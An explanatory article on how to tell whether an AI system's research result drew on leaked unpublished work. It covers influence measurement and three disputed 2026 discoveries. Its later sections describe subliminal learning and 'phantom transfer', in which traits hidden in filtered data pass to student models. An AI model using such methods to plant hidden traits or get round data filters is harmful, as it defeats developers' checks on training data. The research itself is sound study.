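# When Two AI Systems Reach the Same Method: Telling Independent Reasoning from Leaked Ideas

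## What it means for a text to influence a model

Artificial intelligence systems now produce research results, including proofs of long-open problems in mathematics. Sometimes two such systems, or a system and a human team, reach the same method at nearly the same time, and one side suspects that its unpublished work leaked to the other. This happened in September 2026 with work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. People tend to suspect that the developer trained its model on the unpublished drafts. Even if the developer truthfully denies this, the drafts may still have influenced the model, because a text can influence a model in four ways. The developer can train the model on the text itself. The text can influence the model indirectly, through training data that other models wrote or that a developer derived from its users. The model can read the text while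 it works. Or the text can reach the people who choose the problem and write the instructions.

Here, a source influences a system if the system would have produced something different without that source. Leakage is influence, by any route, from a source the system was not supposed to have. It can be unintentional.

### How developers build a model and put it to work

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with code that uses them to predict text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of learning to complete the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first the model's completions are close to random. Training adjusts the weights slightly, again and again over millions of sentences, and the predictions improve. OpenAI adds that the finished model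 keeps no copies of its training texts. The model doesn't store them as documents, but some training text can still be recovered from it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that extracted phone numbers and usernames from trained models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into stages. Pretraining runs for weeks or months over billions or trillions of examples and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine this model. They may train it further on a chosen dataset (fine-tuning) or use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes others. The reward can be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Developers also use distillation, training a "student" model on the outputs of a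 stronger "teacher".

A model's weights stay fixed after training, so a conversation does not change them. The context does change from one request to the next. It includes everything the model reads while it works: the prompt, retrieved pages, tool results, memory and messages from other agents. An agent is a model given tools and software that let it plan and act over many steps. Retrieval means fetching documents during the work and adding them to the context. When agents work in groups, each one's messages enter the context of others, so a page that one agent finds can affect agents that never opened it. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that solved the problem had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, with access to a stored copy of the internet.

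Developers keep training their models, so "fixed" describes only a single version. OpenAI moved its agents to a newer version of the model partway through that effort. The question of what "the model" had trained on therefore applies to every version that took part.

### Four routes from a text to an output

The simplest route is direct training, in which the text itself is in the training data. The text may be unpublished. OpenAI says its data comes from the public internet, partner organizations, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Whether a draft pasted into a chat window can become training data depends on the account and its settings. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' inputs or outputs by default, while personal ChatGPT users have to opt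 out. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) asked users of its Claude apps to choose whether their chats and coding sessions could be used for training, and extended storage to five years for those who agreed.

In indirect training, a model learns from data derived from a text rather than from the text itself. A developer might strip the names and account details from user conversations and train on what remains, or have one model write practice problems for another. In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the rival mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. The intermediate data need not resemble the source. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for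 owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers picked up the trait. The result may not extend to proofs, which are much richer than a favorite animal, and Nature Asia notes that the researchers call the traits simplistic and the mechanism unclear.

A text can influence a model through its context, which training records cannot reveal. A draft on a public page, in a connected folder or in another agent's message can change the model's answer without changing its weights. A search of the training data would then find no trace of the draft, but this would not rule out the draft's influence.

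The remaining route is through people, and it is the easiest to forget because no data has to enter the system. OpenAI says that its staff heard a rumor on September 1 that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions, and that the rumor helped inspire the decision to try the system on all the open ones. The company also says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the other team's work before publication. Both statements can be true, because a rumor can lead people to redirect a great deal of computing power without revealing any of the mathematics.

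### The counterfactual definition

The same comparison applies to all four routes. Take a system and a source S. Let P₁ be the probability distribution of the system's outputs with S present, and P₀ the distribution with S absent and everything else equal. Then

influence of S = D(P₁, P₀)

where D is some measure of the difference between two distributions, equal to zero when they are identical. If the argument is over one particular method m, a simple choice is

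Δ(m) = P₁(m) − P₀(m)

that is, how much more often the system reaches m when it has the source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system reaches m in 70 runs out of 100 with a rival's draft in its context and in 50 out of 100 without it. The draft has an influence of 20 percentage points. But a system without the draft would still have reached m half the time, and a run that ends in m carries no label saying which kind of run it was.

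For training data, researchers have carried out this comparison literally. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving every model a random quarter of the documents. For each document x they then computed

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

where accuracy is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. One news text in capital letters scored about 0.65, so having trained on it raised accuracy by some 65 percentage points. Formulaic reports about stock options scored below 0.04. Models predicted those about as well without the particular report, because many near-copies of it remained in the data. This matters in a dispute, since deleting a file does not delete its content from everywhere else; in an extreme form of the problem, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text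 They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) documents word-for-word completions of passages absent from the training data.

The choice of D also matters. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which removing one training point barely changes the average prediction but makes the predictions much more scattered. Comparing only the averages would make that point seem unimportant.

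"Everything else equal" leaves several choices open. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence figure has no definite meaning until one states which behavior it measures, how the data is changed, and how the changed data produces a changed model. They tested this on a simple image classifier, small enough for exact calculation, so approximation error could not affect the results. Removing a training example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings of which examples mattered most, so two experts can both calculate correctly and still disagree. In a dispute over leaked work, a developer who denies influence ought to say whether "without S" means without the draft, without the draft and every paraphrase of it, or without the rumor as well.

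When the text is in the model's context, the comparison takes little enough compute to run on everyday questions. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models a question together with a user's suggested answer, then asked it four more times without the suggestion. If the model gave the suggested answer at first and at most once in the four repeats, they counted the suggestion as influential. If it gave that answer in at least three of the repeats, they counted the suggestion as making no difference, even if the first answer matched it. They did not score cases where the answer appeared in two of the four repeats.

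A model's statement that it worked alone, or that it had help, is weak evidence. In the same experiment, nine of eleven leading models credited the suggestion in only 1 to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of such cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. These were short factual questions, and models might behave differently on a long proof.

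### Why one output cannot show the difference

A text influences a model if the distribution of the model's outputs differs with and without it. A single output is one draw from one of these distributions, and draws vary a lot. Models normally pick each token partly at random, but outputs can differ even at "temperature 0", a setting that always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and getting 80 different texts. All the outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". They diverged because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding. The effects are larger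 in models that reason at length, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early on can cascade into different chains of thought. The same system can therefore take two different approaches to a problem on two occasions, even when its sources are the same.

Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical texts by keeping the order of the arithmetic constant. That helps an experimenter who can run the system with and without the source, but not an outsider who has one finished proof and no output from the other condition to compare it with.

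Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress that retraining on identical data will generally give a different model, because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary. Even a developer who trained a second model without the disputed text would have only one model of each kind, and the difference between them could be partly due to chance. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on how models memorize private text, notes that comparing two models trained alike except for the text gives the right answer on average, but that the result from a single pair is noisy.

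### Four levels of overlap

The formula also requires a choice of m. Two pieces of work can overlap in the choice of problem, the general direction (such as seeking a counterexample instead of a proof), the key step of the argument, or the wording. Each level has its own Δ, and a leak at one level does not imply a leak at another. News that someone has solved a problem can lead a rival to work on it without hinting at how to solve it. A colleague's informal summary can convey the key step without the original wording. Two pieces of work may also share wording only because both use their field's standard definitions.

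*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) shows that a text can match an earlier paper's method without matching its wording. Thirteen experts searched for borrowed ideas in 50 research documents written by AI. They scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point), with 4 meaning that a significant part of the method came from two or three papers. After checking with the earlier papers' authors, Gupta and Pruthi put 24% of the documents at 4 or 5, or 36% including cases where those authors could not be reached. The documents that scored 5 had passed an automated plagiarism check. Experts who are looking for borrowing may well find more of it than neutral readers would, and a high score records a resemblance to earlier work without establishing how it arose.

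People in a dispute often address a different level of influence from the one alleged. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of the two Navier–Stokes efforts that "the approaches appear to be different", as Axios reported. Different approaches would be evidence against a leak of the key step, but would have no bearing on the choice of problem, where OpenAI acknowledges the rumor.

### When a shared source explains the agreement

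If the key steps match, A's unpublished work may have influenced B's. Alternatively, both sides may have read the same earlier papers, C, and taken the same next step, with no influence between them.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the general rule in a 1956 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the rule is that when two kinds of event occur together more often than they would by chance, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. Reichenbach's example is a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants, not because one infects the other. Suppose the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the rest. Both are then ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their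 illnesses were unrelated.

Mathematicians often draw on the same earlier work. Scientific American credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with originally developing forcing, the approach the AI used on Navier–Stokes. Two groups that start from the work of these two mathematicians may well reach similar methods without influencing each other.

Similarity alone cannot show whether B drew on A's draft or only on a source they shared, C, because either could make their outputs similar. Removing A's draft would shift B's distribution of outputs if there was a leak, but not if the shared source was the only cause. Both explanations can also be true, if B took the general direction from C and the key step from A.

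Reichenbach's principle does offer one further handle. If C is the only link, then once we know what C contained, A's choices tell us nothing more about B's:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

Agreement beyond what C accounts for would point to some other connection. That connection could still be innocent, such as a second shared source like a lecture both sides attended or a commercial model both sides used. The principle also concerns patterns over many cases, while a dispute usually involves only one. In the troupe's case, the food was bad on about 88% of the nights when both actors were ill, and on the other 12% they fell ill separately.

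## Three disputes over AI discoveries in 2026

Between August and October 2026, researchers in three cases said they suspected that their ideas had leaked. In each case, they had put unpublished work into an AI company's product, and the company then announced a similar result from its own AI. The disputes concern the Navier–Stokes equations, a question in group theory, and an enzyme system found in viruses. None of the researchers claims to have proof.

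### Forced and unforced fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f an outside force. If f is zero, the problem is unforced: the fluid starts out moving and nothing pushes it afterwards, like tea that goes on swirling after someone takes out the spoon. In the forced problem the spoon keeps stirring. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

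Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid's velocity can grow without limit in a finite time, called blowup or a singularity. A rough force, one that varies abruptly, could more or less impose the blowup directly, so the official Millennium Prize problem allows only smooth forces. Two of the problem's four versions, A and B, state that an unforced fluid always stays smooth, and the other two, C and D, state that a fluid under a smooth force can blow up. Zero counts as a smooth force, so an unforced blowup would also prove C or D, which makes it the stronger result. OpenAI's agents found an unforced blowup for the Euler equations and a forced one for Navier–Stokes.

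### Who had what in the Navier–Stokes case

Tristan Buckmaster is a mathematics professor at New York University. Levent Alpöge works at Anthropic. Smithsonian Magazine notes that he also used an Anthropic model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials. The two worked together privately, with no agreement between their employers.

They started from the forced blowups of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which needed rough forces, and tried to make the forces smooth. Progress was slow for most of a year, and they got only as far as the equations for a fluid seeping through a porous material. On August 15 they obtained blowup with smooth forcing for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which add buoyancy. A week later they verified the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. They also believed they had a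 blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened friction, but had not finished checking it.

Language models did much of this work. The pair used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, among others, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. So OpenAI's servers held the Euler proof, or drafts of it, before OpenAI began its own effort.

The table lists the dates Buckmaster gives alongside those in OpenAI's account. The date of the pair's release comes from *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on AI systems overtaking scientists.

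| Date | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| August 15 | Obtain forced blowup for Euler | |
| August 22 | Verify the proof in Lean | |
| August 28 | | Begins training a new internal model |
| September 1 | | Hears rumors and launches its agents |
| September 3 | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI | The mathematician replies and asks for details |
| September 5 | | Agents reach forced blowup for Navier–Stokes |
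| September 6 | Buckmaster speaks with OpenAI twice | Completes the Lean verification |
| September 7 | Release their results | |
| September 8 | | Announces its proof |

OpenAI says it gave the four versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, along with some easier problems, including unforced Euler, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. The company then moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof to build on. It also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean.

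If the Euler group started at the same time as the rest, it finished on about September 3, the day Buckmaster first wrote to OpenAI. An investigator would want to know whether his email caused the change of plan. OpenAI attributes the change to the Euler proof. In the email, as he quotes it, Buckmaster named neither the equations nor the method, but he confirmed that he and Alpöge had results they were about to post, which could have given OpenAI a reason to hurry.

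The work on Navier–Stokes alone took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens of output. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the roughly 300 billion tokens used for all the attempted problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Agents with a finished proof to copy would hardly have needed so many tokens, but agents given only a hint about which direction to take might have, since they would still have had nearly all of the work to do.

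### Buckmaster's concerns

Buckmaster is concerned mainly because of the word "forced". When OpenAI told him on September 6 that its model had proved a forced blowup, he recognized the approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had introduced and that he and Alpöge had quietly chosen. He knew of almost nobody else working on it. In his view, a model given only the problem statement would not find that approach in a few days.

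This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because versions C and D of the official problem already include a force, and OpenAI says it assigned agents to both versions. A distinctive step inside the proof would be a better clue than the word "forced", but Buckmaster had not seen the proof when he raised the concern.

The timing also troubled him. Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. Buckmaster asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt, and says the company eventually agreed that it was within the previous few days, after word of their work had reached it. Scientific American describes the allegation as a claim that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that the pair were using a specific method on a related one. According to The Next Web, OpenAI denies Buckmaster's account of how the work began. The company acknowledges a rumor,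 but says it was that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved and included nothing about a method. The disagreement over what the rumor contained matters because the words "smooth forcing" would have been a real mathematical hint, while the names of the two problems alone would not.

He also says that OpenAI's description of the work changed during the calls. He first heard that the model had simply received the problem statement, then that a whole team had worked on the problem, tried easier problems first, and used Codex to write the prompt he had seen. Much of this agrees with what OpenAI published two days later. The description may have changed only because the people on the call did not know the details, since colleagues were sending them corrections as they spoke. Even so, an early verbal account of such a project is poor evidence of how much people steered it.

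Finally, Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data. That answers whether the model had access to the sessions in its context, but not whether it had trained on them. He asked about training again and says he got no answer.

He says he does not know how OpenAI's model found its proof or whether OpenAI used his data, and that he is not accusing anyone. The two sides also quarreled over credit. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement that would recognize the pair's priority, and Buckmaster says he turned down two proposals he found unacceptable.

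### What OpenAI denies and what it leaves open

In its September 8 statement, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before release. If that is true, the drafts were not in the agents' context, and the people who wrote the prompts did not have them. OpenAI also said that nobody accessed "specific user data" to solve the problem. It was less definite about training, because it added a caveat about de-identified data.

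The word "specific" does not rule out the use of data about users in bulk. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of an article by Tom Howarth in *Science*, explains that a company could analyze many conversations together to learn which problems attract attention, where researchers are stuck, and which approaches seem close to success. In a small field, a few people who keep discussing an unusual problem would stand out even without their names. Howarth presents this as a possibility but has no evidence that it contributed to any of the disputes.

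OpenAI also argues from the mathematics. It says that the proofs "differ significantly" and that even the results differ for Euler, where the pair used a force and OpenAI's agents did not. The Euler results do differ, which is evidence against the agents having copied the pair's theorem, but it is weaker evidence about where the forced Navier–Stokes proof came from. OpenAI's best argument about that proof is its account that the agents built on their own unforced Euler proof. If the agents' messages confirm this, any leaked idea must have entered through that Euler proof or been added afterwards, and a specialist could look for it in both places. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts.

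Research POP, again following Howarth's article of October 20, reports that OpenAI investigated and concluded that the pair's recent use of Codex "could not have influenced" either the model or its proof. This denial is firmer than the one in September, but narrower. It covers only Codex, and only recent use, whereas Buckmaster says the drafts went into Codex over the whole project. It also does not address the rumor, which reached the model through people.

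The statement's value depends on how far back "recent" goes. If it goes back to early August, the statement covers the Euler proof and everything after it, which is the most important material. If it covers only the days just before September 1, the statement excludes the August 15 proof. The word comes from a summary of a news article, so OpenAI's own wording may have been more exact. "Could not have" suggests a reason based on dates or on how data moves within the company, such as the sessions coming too late to enter any training data. For older sessions, the September caveat about de-identified data still applies.

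### The non-sofic group

The Navier–Stokes caveat revived an earlier complaint. On August 1 OpenAI announced that Astra had settled ten open problems, one of which concerned groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. Astra built the first known group that is not sofic.

Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, had been working on related problems. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he and a Dresden colleague had spent months using ChatGPT to work on the expander matching problem, a question about pairing up the points of highly connected networks, and on extensions of Thom's earlier research with Gabor Kun. Most researchers preferred to approach non-sofic groups through quantum games, in which the players share entangled particles, so Thom was surprised that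 Astra took the same route he and Kun had.

Agreement on an unpopular route is stronger evidence of a leak than agreement on a popular one. But the extensions in Thom's chats built on older research, and his and Kun's earlier publications could have led Astra to the same route. To distinguish a leak from the influence of published work, someone would have to find a step in Astra's proof that appears in the chats but not in the published papers.

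Shortly after the announcement, Thom wrote to two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck, to ask whether his exchanges had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof. According to Thom, Sellke replied in a single line that this did not happen. Thom took the reply as an answer to both questions. When OpenAI said in September that it could not rule out de-identified data in Buckmaster's case, he concluded that Sellke had addressed only direct access. Thom now calls the reply unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest.

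That conclusion is understandable, but it does not follow from the September statement alone, which was about other people's data and a newer model. OpenAI may have checked Thom's account and found that nothing from it went into training. Or Sellke may have meant only that the chats themselves were not in the training data, without considering data derived from them, in which case the answer was incomplete but perhaps given in good faith. The one-line denial does not show which explanation is right, and Thom has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for it. OpenAI had not publicly addressed Thom's posts by September 10.

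Thom switched off model training in his account settings on June 29, 33 days before the announcement, but the setting does not cover earlier chats. His work went on for months, so some of it probably took place before that date. Users also cannot check what the setting does. 张 reports that David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, argues that even people who opt out of training, or never use these systems, cannot be sure their information is safe. Thom does not claim to have proof that OpenAI used his work.

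### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

The third dispute concerns Anthropic. On September 23 the company introduced a biology research group, formed that spring, and its first result. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defense system they later turned into a gene-editing tool, as an odd series of repeats in bacterial DNA.

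About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they started with over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, then narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. The find began when one agent noticed "by eye" a series of repeats in the DNA beside the gene for one of these enzymes. Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) also highlights this detail.

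Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It has three parts: the enzyme, a partner gene next to it, and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Anthropic says that Claude appears to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner protein. In the laboratory, the repeats produced short RNA molecules when a virus infected the cell, so they have some function, but nobody yet knows what it is. The claim of discovery and the question of overlap therefore both rest on having noticed the pattern.

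Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group noticed it first. 张 reports that the group had studied related enzymes since 2022 and that its unpublished work also describes the repeats near the enzyme and the associated molecules. Mestre had used Claude heavily during his doctorate, and his private account held drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems. The New York Times reported his objection within days of the announcement, and The Irish Times ran the same story as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). CNN followed on October 8 with a story by Katie Hunt (2026), *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre told CNN that the two groups had made "essentially the same finding" rather than just studied similar proteins.

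He does not say that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and he accepts that he cannot show it had any influence. According to Recul, he thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. This is a different complaint from leakage, because people who knew the field could have pointed the agents toward a promising family of enzymes without seeing his drafts.

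Outside scientists disagree about how much the people contributed. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field", and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the agent had taken a broad direction and then used its own judgment about what mattered. Anthropic says its staff contributed only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. But the prompt could still have guided the agents a great deal. Agents told to look for anything unusual in a DNA database have far more to find on their own than agents told to look at what lies next to reverse transcriptases.

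According to 张, Anthropic replied that it had not known of any research describing the same finding, and that Claude's particular contribution was to recognize that these enzymes belonged to a larger system. The company also said that Claude was not trained on user transcripts. Anthropic thus addressed direct training and the possibility that the idea reached Claude through people, but it did not mention data derived from transcripts, a possibility OpenAI left open in its own case.

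The statement about training should also specify a model and a date. Since 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed it to train on the chats of users who agree. The company may have meant that it did not train the model that ran this search on such chats, or that it had not trained on Mestre's. It would help to know which model ran the search and whether Mestre had agreed to training.

*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that Mestre has stopped using Claude despite Anthropic's denial. Other scientists have also become more cautious. Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproductive epigenetics at the University of Münster, told reporters that she now uses AI only to check code for errors, after replacing her variable names with generic labels that reveal nothing about the experiment.

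### How the three cases compare

| | Navier–Stokes | Non-sofic group | Enzyme system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Both sides proved forced blowups, for different equations | Same route, which most specialists did not favor | Same DNA pattern, according to Mestre |
| Access | Drafts in Codex throughout the project | Months of ChatGPT sessions | Dissertation drafts and analyses in a private Claude account |
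| Timing | OpenAI started 17 days after the pair's Euler proof, on hearing rumors | Announcement 33 days after Thom opted out of training | Mestre's group began in 2022, Anthropic's in spring 2026 |
| Company's answer | No one saw the work; recent Codex use had no influence; de-identified data possible but unlikely | A one-line denial | No training on user transcripts; no knowledge of earlier work |
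| Main unknowns | What the rumor contained; what became of older Codex sessions | What the denial covered and what it was based on | What the prompt asked for; how closely the findings match |

If Mestre is right, the enzyme case has the closest overlap. But the repeats are a feature of the DNA, so two groups that search the same sequences can both find them without any contact. A theorem may have many proofs, so agreement on an unusual one needs more explaining. Thom's overlap is therefore more informative than Mestre's, although this depends on Thom's own judgment of how unusual his route was.

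In all three cases, the company held the disputed material on its servers because a customer had put it there. A leak was therefore possible, so none of the three suspicions is far-fetched. But storage is only weak evidence that the material went any further, since a company can keep a conversation for years without training on it or letting an agent read it.

Navier–Stokes is the only one of the three disputes in which the company acknowledges that news of someone else's progress helped prompt its effort. The dispute is therefore about what happened after the company chose the problem. In the other two cases, nothing comparable connects the researcher's work to the company's decision to start.

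The disputes also differ in what evidence outsiders can see. Buckmaster and Alpöge have released their Euler proof and OpenAI has released its Navier–Stokes proof, so any specialist can compare the two for a shared step. Thom's chats and Mestre's drafts are private. As Recul points out, outsiders cannot yet compare Mestre's evidence with Anthropic's, and until he publishes, the only evidence that the findings are the same is his own statement.

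## How training can pass on data that was never in the training set

A company that says it did not train a model on a draft has to decide what counts as the draft. An earlier version with a different second page is a separate file, and so is a practice problem that another model wrote after reading the draft, but either could teach a new model some of the draft's contents. These indirect routes differ greatly in how much of the draft they can pass on, and researchers have tested only some of them.

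### Near-copies and fragments

To check whether a text is in the training data, developers usually search for shared n-grams, which are runs of n tokens in a row. A large n misses copies with small edits, while a small n flags any document that shares a stock phrase. Ken Liu and colleagues note in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that GPT-4's developers looked for matches of 50 characters and Llama 3's for matches of eight tokens. Whether a model counts as having trained on a text can therefore depend on which company's definition is used.

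Liu and colleagues trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every page and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion weights did so for about 152,000 pages. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of them word for word.

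The main reason was that near-copies remained. Many of the passages came from website templates, such as genealogy pages that repeat the same question about a family's origins with only the surname changed. The researchers checked a random sample of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of all of them in the data. When they deleted everything that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share that survived fell to about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But that filter also removed about 31% of the training data. A five-token filter for a mathematics draft would probably match many unrelated papers too, because mathematicians use the same stock phrases.

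The 40% figure does not apply to a private draft, which has far fewer near-copies than a web template. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a different model and found that the passages this model had memorized were often boilerplate, especially software licenses. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had creatively composed a deleted passage. The models either rebuilt the passage from similar text or continued an obvious pattern.

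In another experiment they added text instead of deleting it. They took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters each, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made 2,000 altered copies of each. They replaced tokens at random in some copies, changed the case of letters in others, and in others kept only short chunks surrounded by random tokens. Then they trained existing models on the altered copies, none of which shared a long n-gram with the original.

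Random replacement worked best. Even a model with half a billion weights could complete the original after training on copies in which about half the tokens were wrong. Across 2,000 such copies, the right token appears about 1,000 times in each position, far more often than any single wrong one, so the errors cancel out. Flipping the case also usually worked, while chunks of 25 tokens mostly failed. Larger models did better, which suggests the largest commercial models would be better still at reassembling a text from damaged copies.

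Making thousands of altered copies of a text requires having the original, so this experiment shows what a dishonest developer could do more than what happens by accident. But *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) found that scattered near-copies are ubiquitous in real data and that the usual tools for removing duplicates leave them in place. Research projects also produce near-copies, because successive drafts of a proof repeat most of each other. Buckmaster and Alpöge put drafts into Codex throughout their work. If some of those sessions had entered the training data, a search for the final draft could have missed them.

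Whether that is possible depends on account settings. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the opt-out rule for personal ChatGPT accounts also applies to Codex. Removing names and account details from a session does little to protect the ideas in it, since all the mathematics stays intact. OpenAI's caveat about de-identified data could therefore cover anything from bare statistics to a nearly complete proof.

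Developers also can't easily remove a text from a finished model. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested methods for making models forget particular passages. The methods often failed to remove the text and also made the models worse, because models reproduce memorized passages partly through their general language ability.

### When one model trains on another's output

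In distillation, a student model can learn from a document that only its teacher has read. What the student learns this way is usually visible in its training data. For example, if a teacher has picked up a proof technique from a draft and uses it in the solutions it writes, the student trains on solutions that show the technique. A search of the student's data for the draft would find nothing, because the solutions are worded differently. The student's developer could therefore truthfully say that the student never trained on the draft.

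The owl experiment by Cloud, Le and colleagues is stranger, because the student learned from number sequences with no visible connection to owls. The researchers had discarded any output that contained anything besides number sequences. They call the effect subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that a teacher model's preference slightly shifts the odds that it will produce particular numbers, in a way that depends on its internal structure. Training a student with the same structure on those numbers can then give it the same preference. On this account, the two models must begin training from the same weights, and shuffling or rewording the data destroys the signal. Cloud and colleagues found the same limit, as the preference passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, an unrelated model.

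The size of the effect can depend heavily on how the student is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. When they adjusted all of a student's weights, it named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time. When they trained only a very small add-on to the weights, called a low-rank adapter (LoRA), it did so 87% of the time. Developers often train such adapters because they are cheaper.

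Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded from similar results that the effect comes from the add-ons themselves, which now looks too strong because Feng and colleagues also got transfer when they adjusted all the weights. This took orders of magnitude more data than a small add-on needed, but commercial training runs have plenty of data.

There is stronger evidence for Nief and colleagues' finding that a teacher's influence can depend on context, so a test can miss it. They trained a student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, under an instruction that the student was ChatGPT. Under the same instruction, about 98% of the student's answers to questions about its preferences mentioned wolves. Under an instruction that it was Qwen, fewer than 1% did. An investigator who tested only with the Qwen instruction would have found no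 influence.

A teacher's numbers can also pass a preference to a student built from a different model, but usually very weakly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) paired small models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or design, and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no preference. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students beat every control, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, typically by less than one point.

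Feng and colleagues describe experiments on "phantom transfer", in which a teacher model that is fond of, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday questions. The researchers delete every answer that mentions the country, and a second model removes answers in which it detects even subtle hints. Student models trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference, including students from other model families. Later work found that the remaining answers do contain faint clues, which people and models can often spot. A written proof has far more room for such clues than an answer to an everyday question.

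### Why a proof idea is harder to pass on

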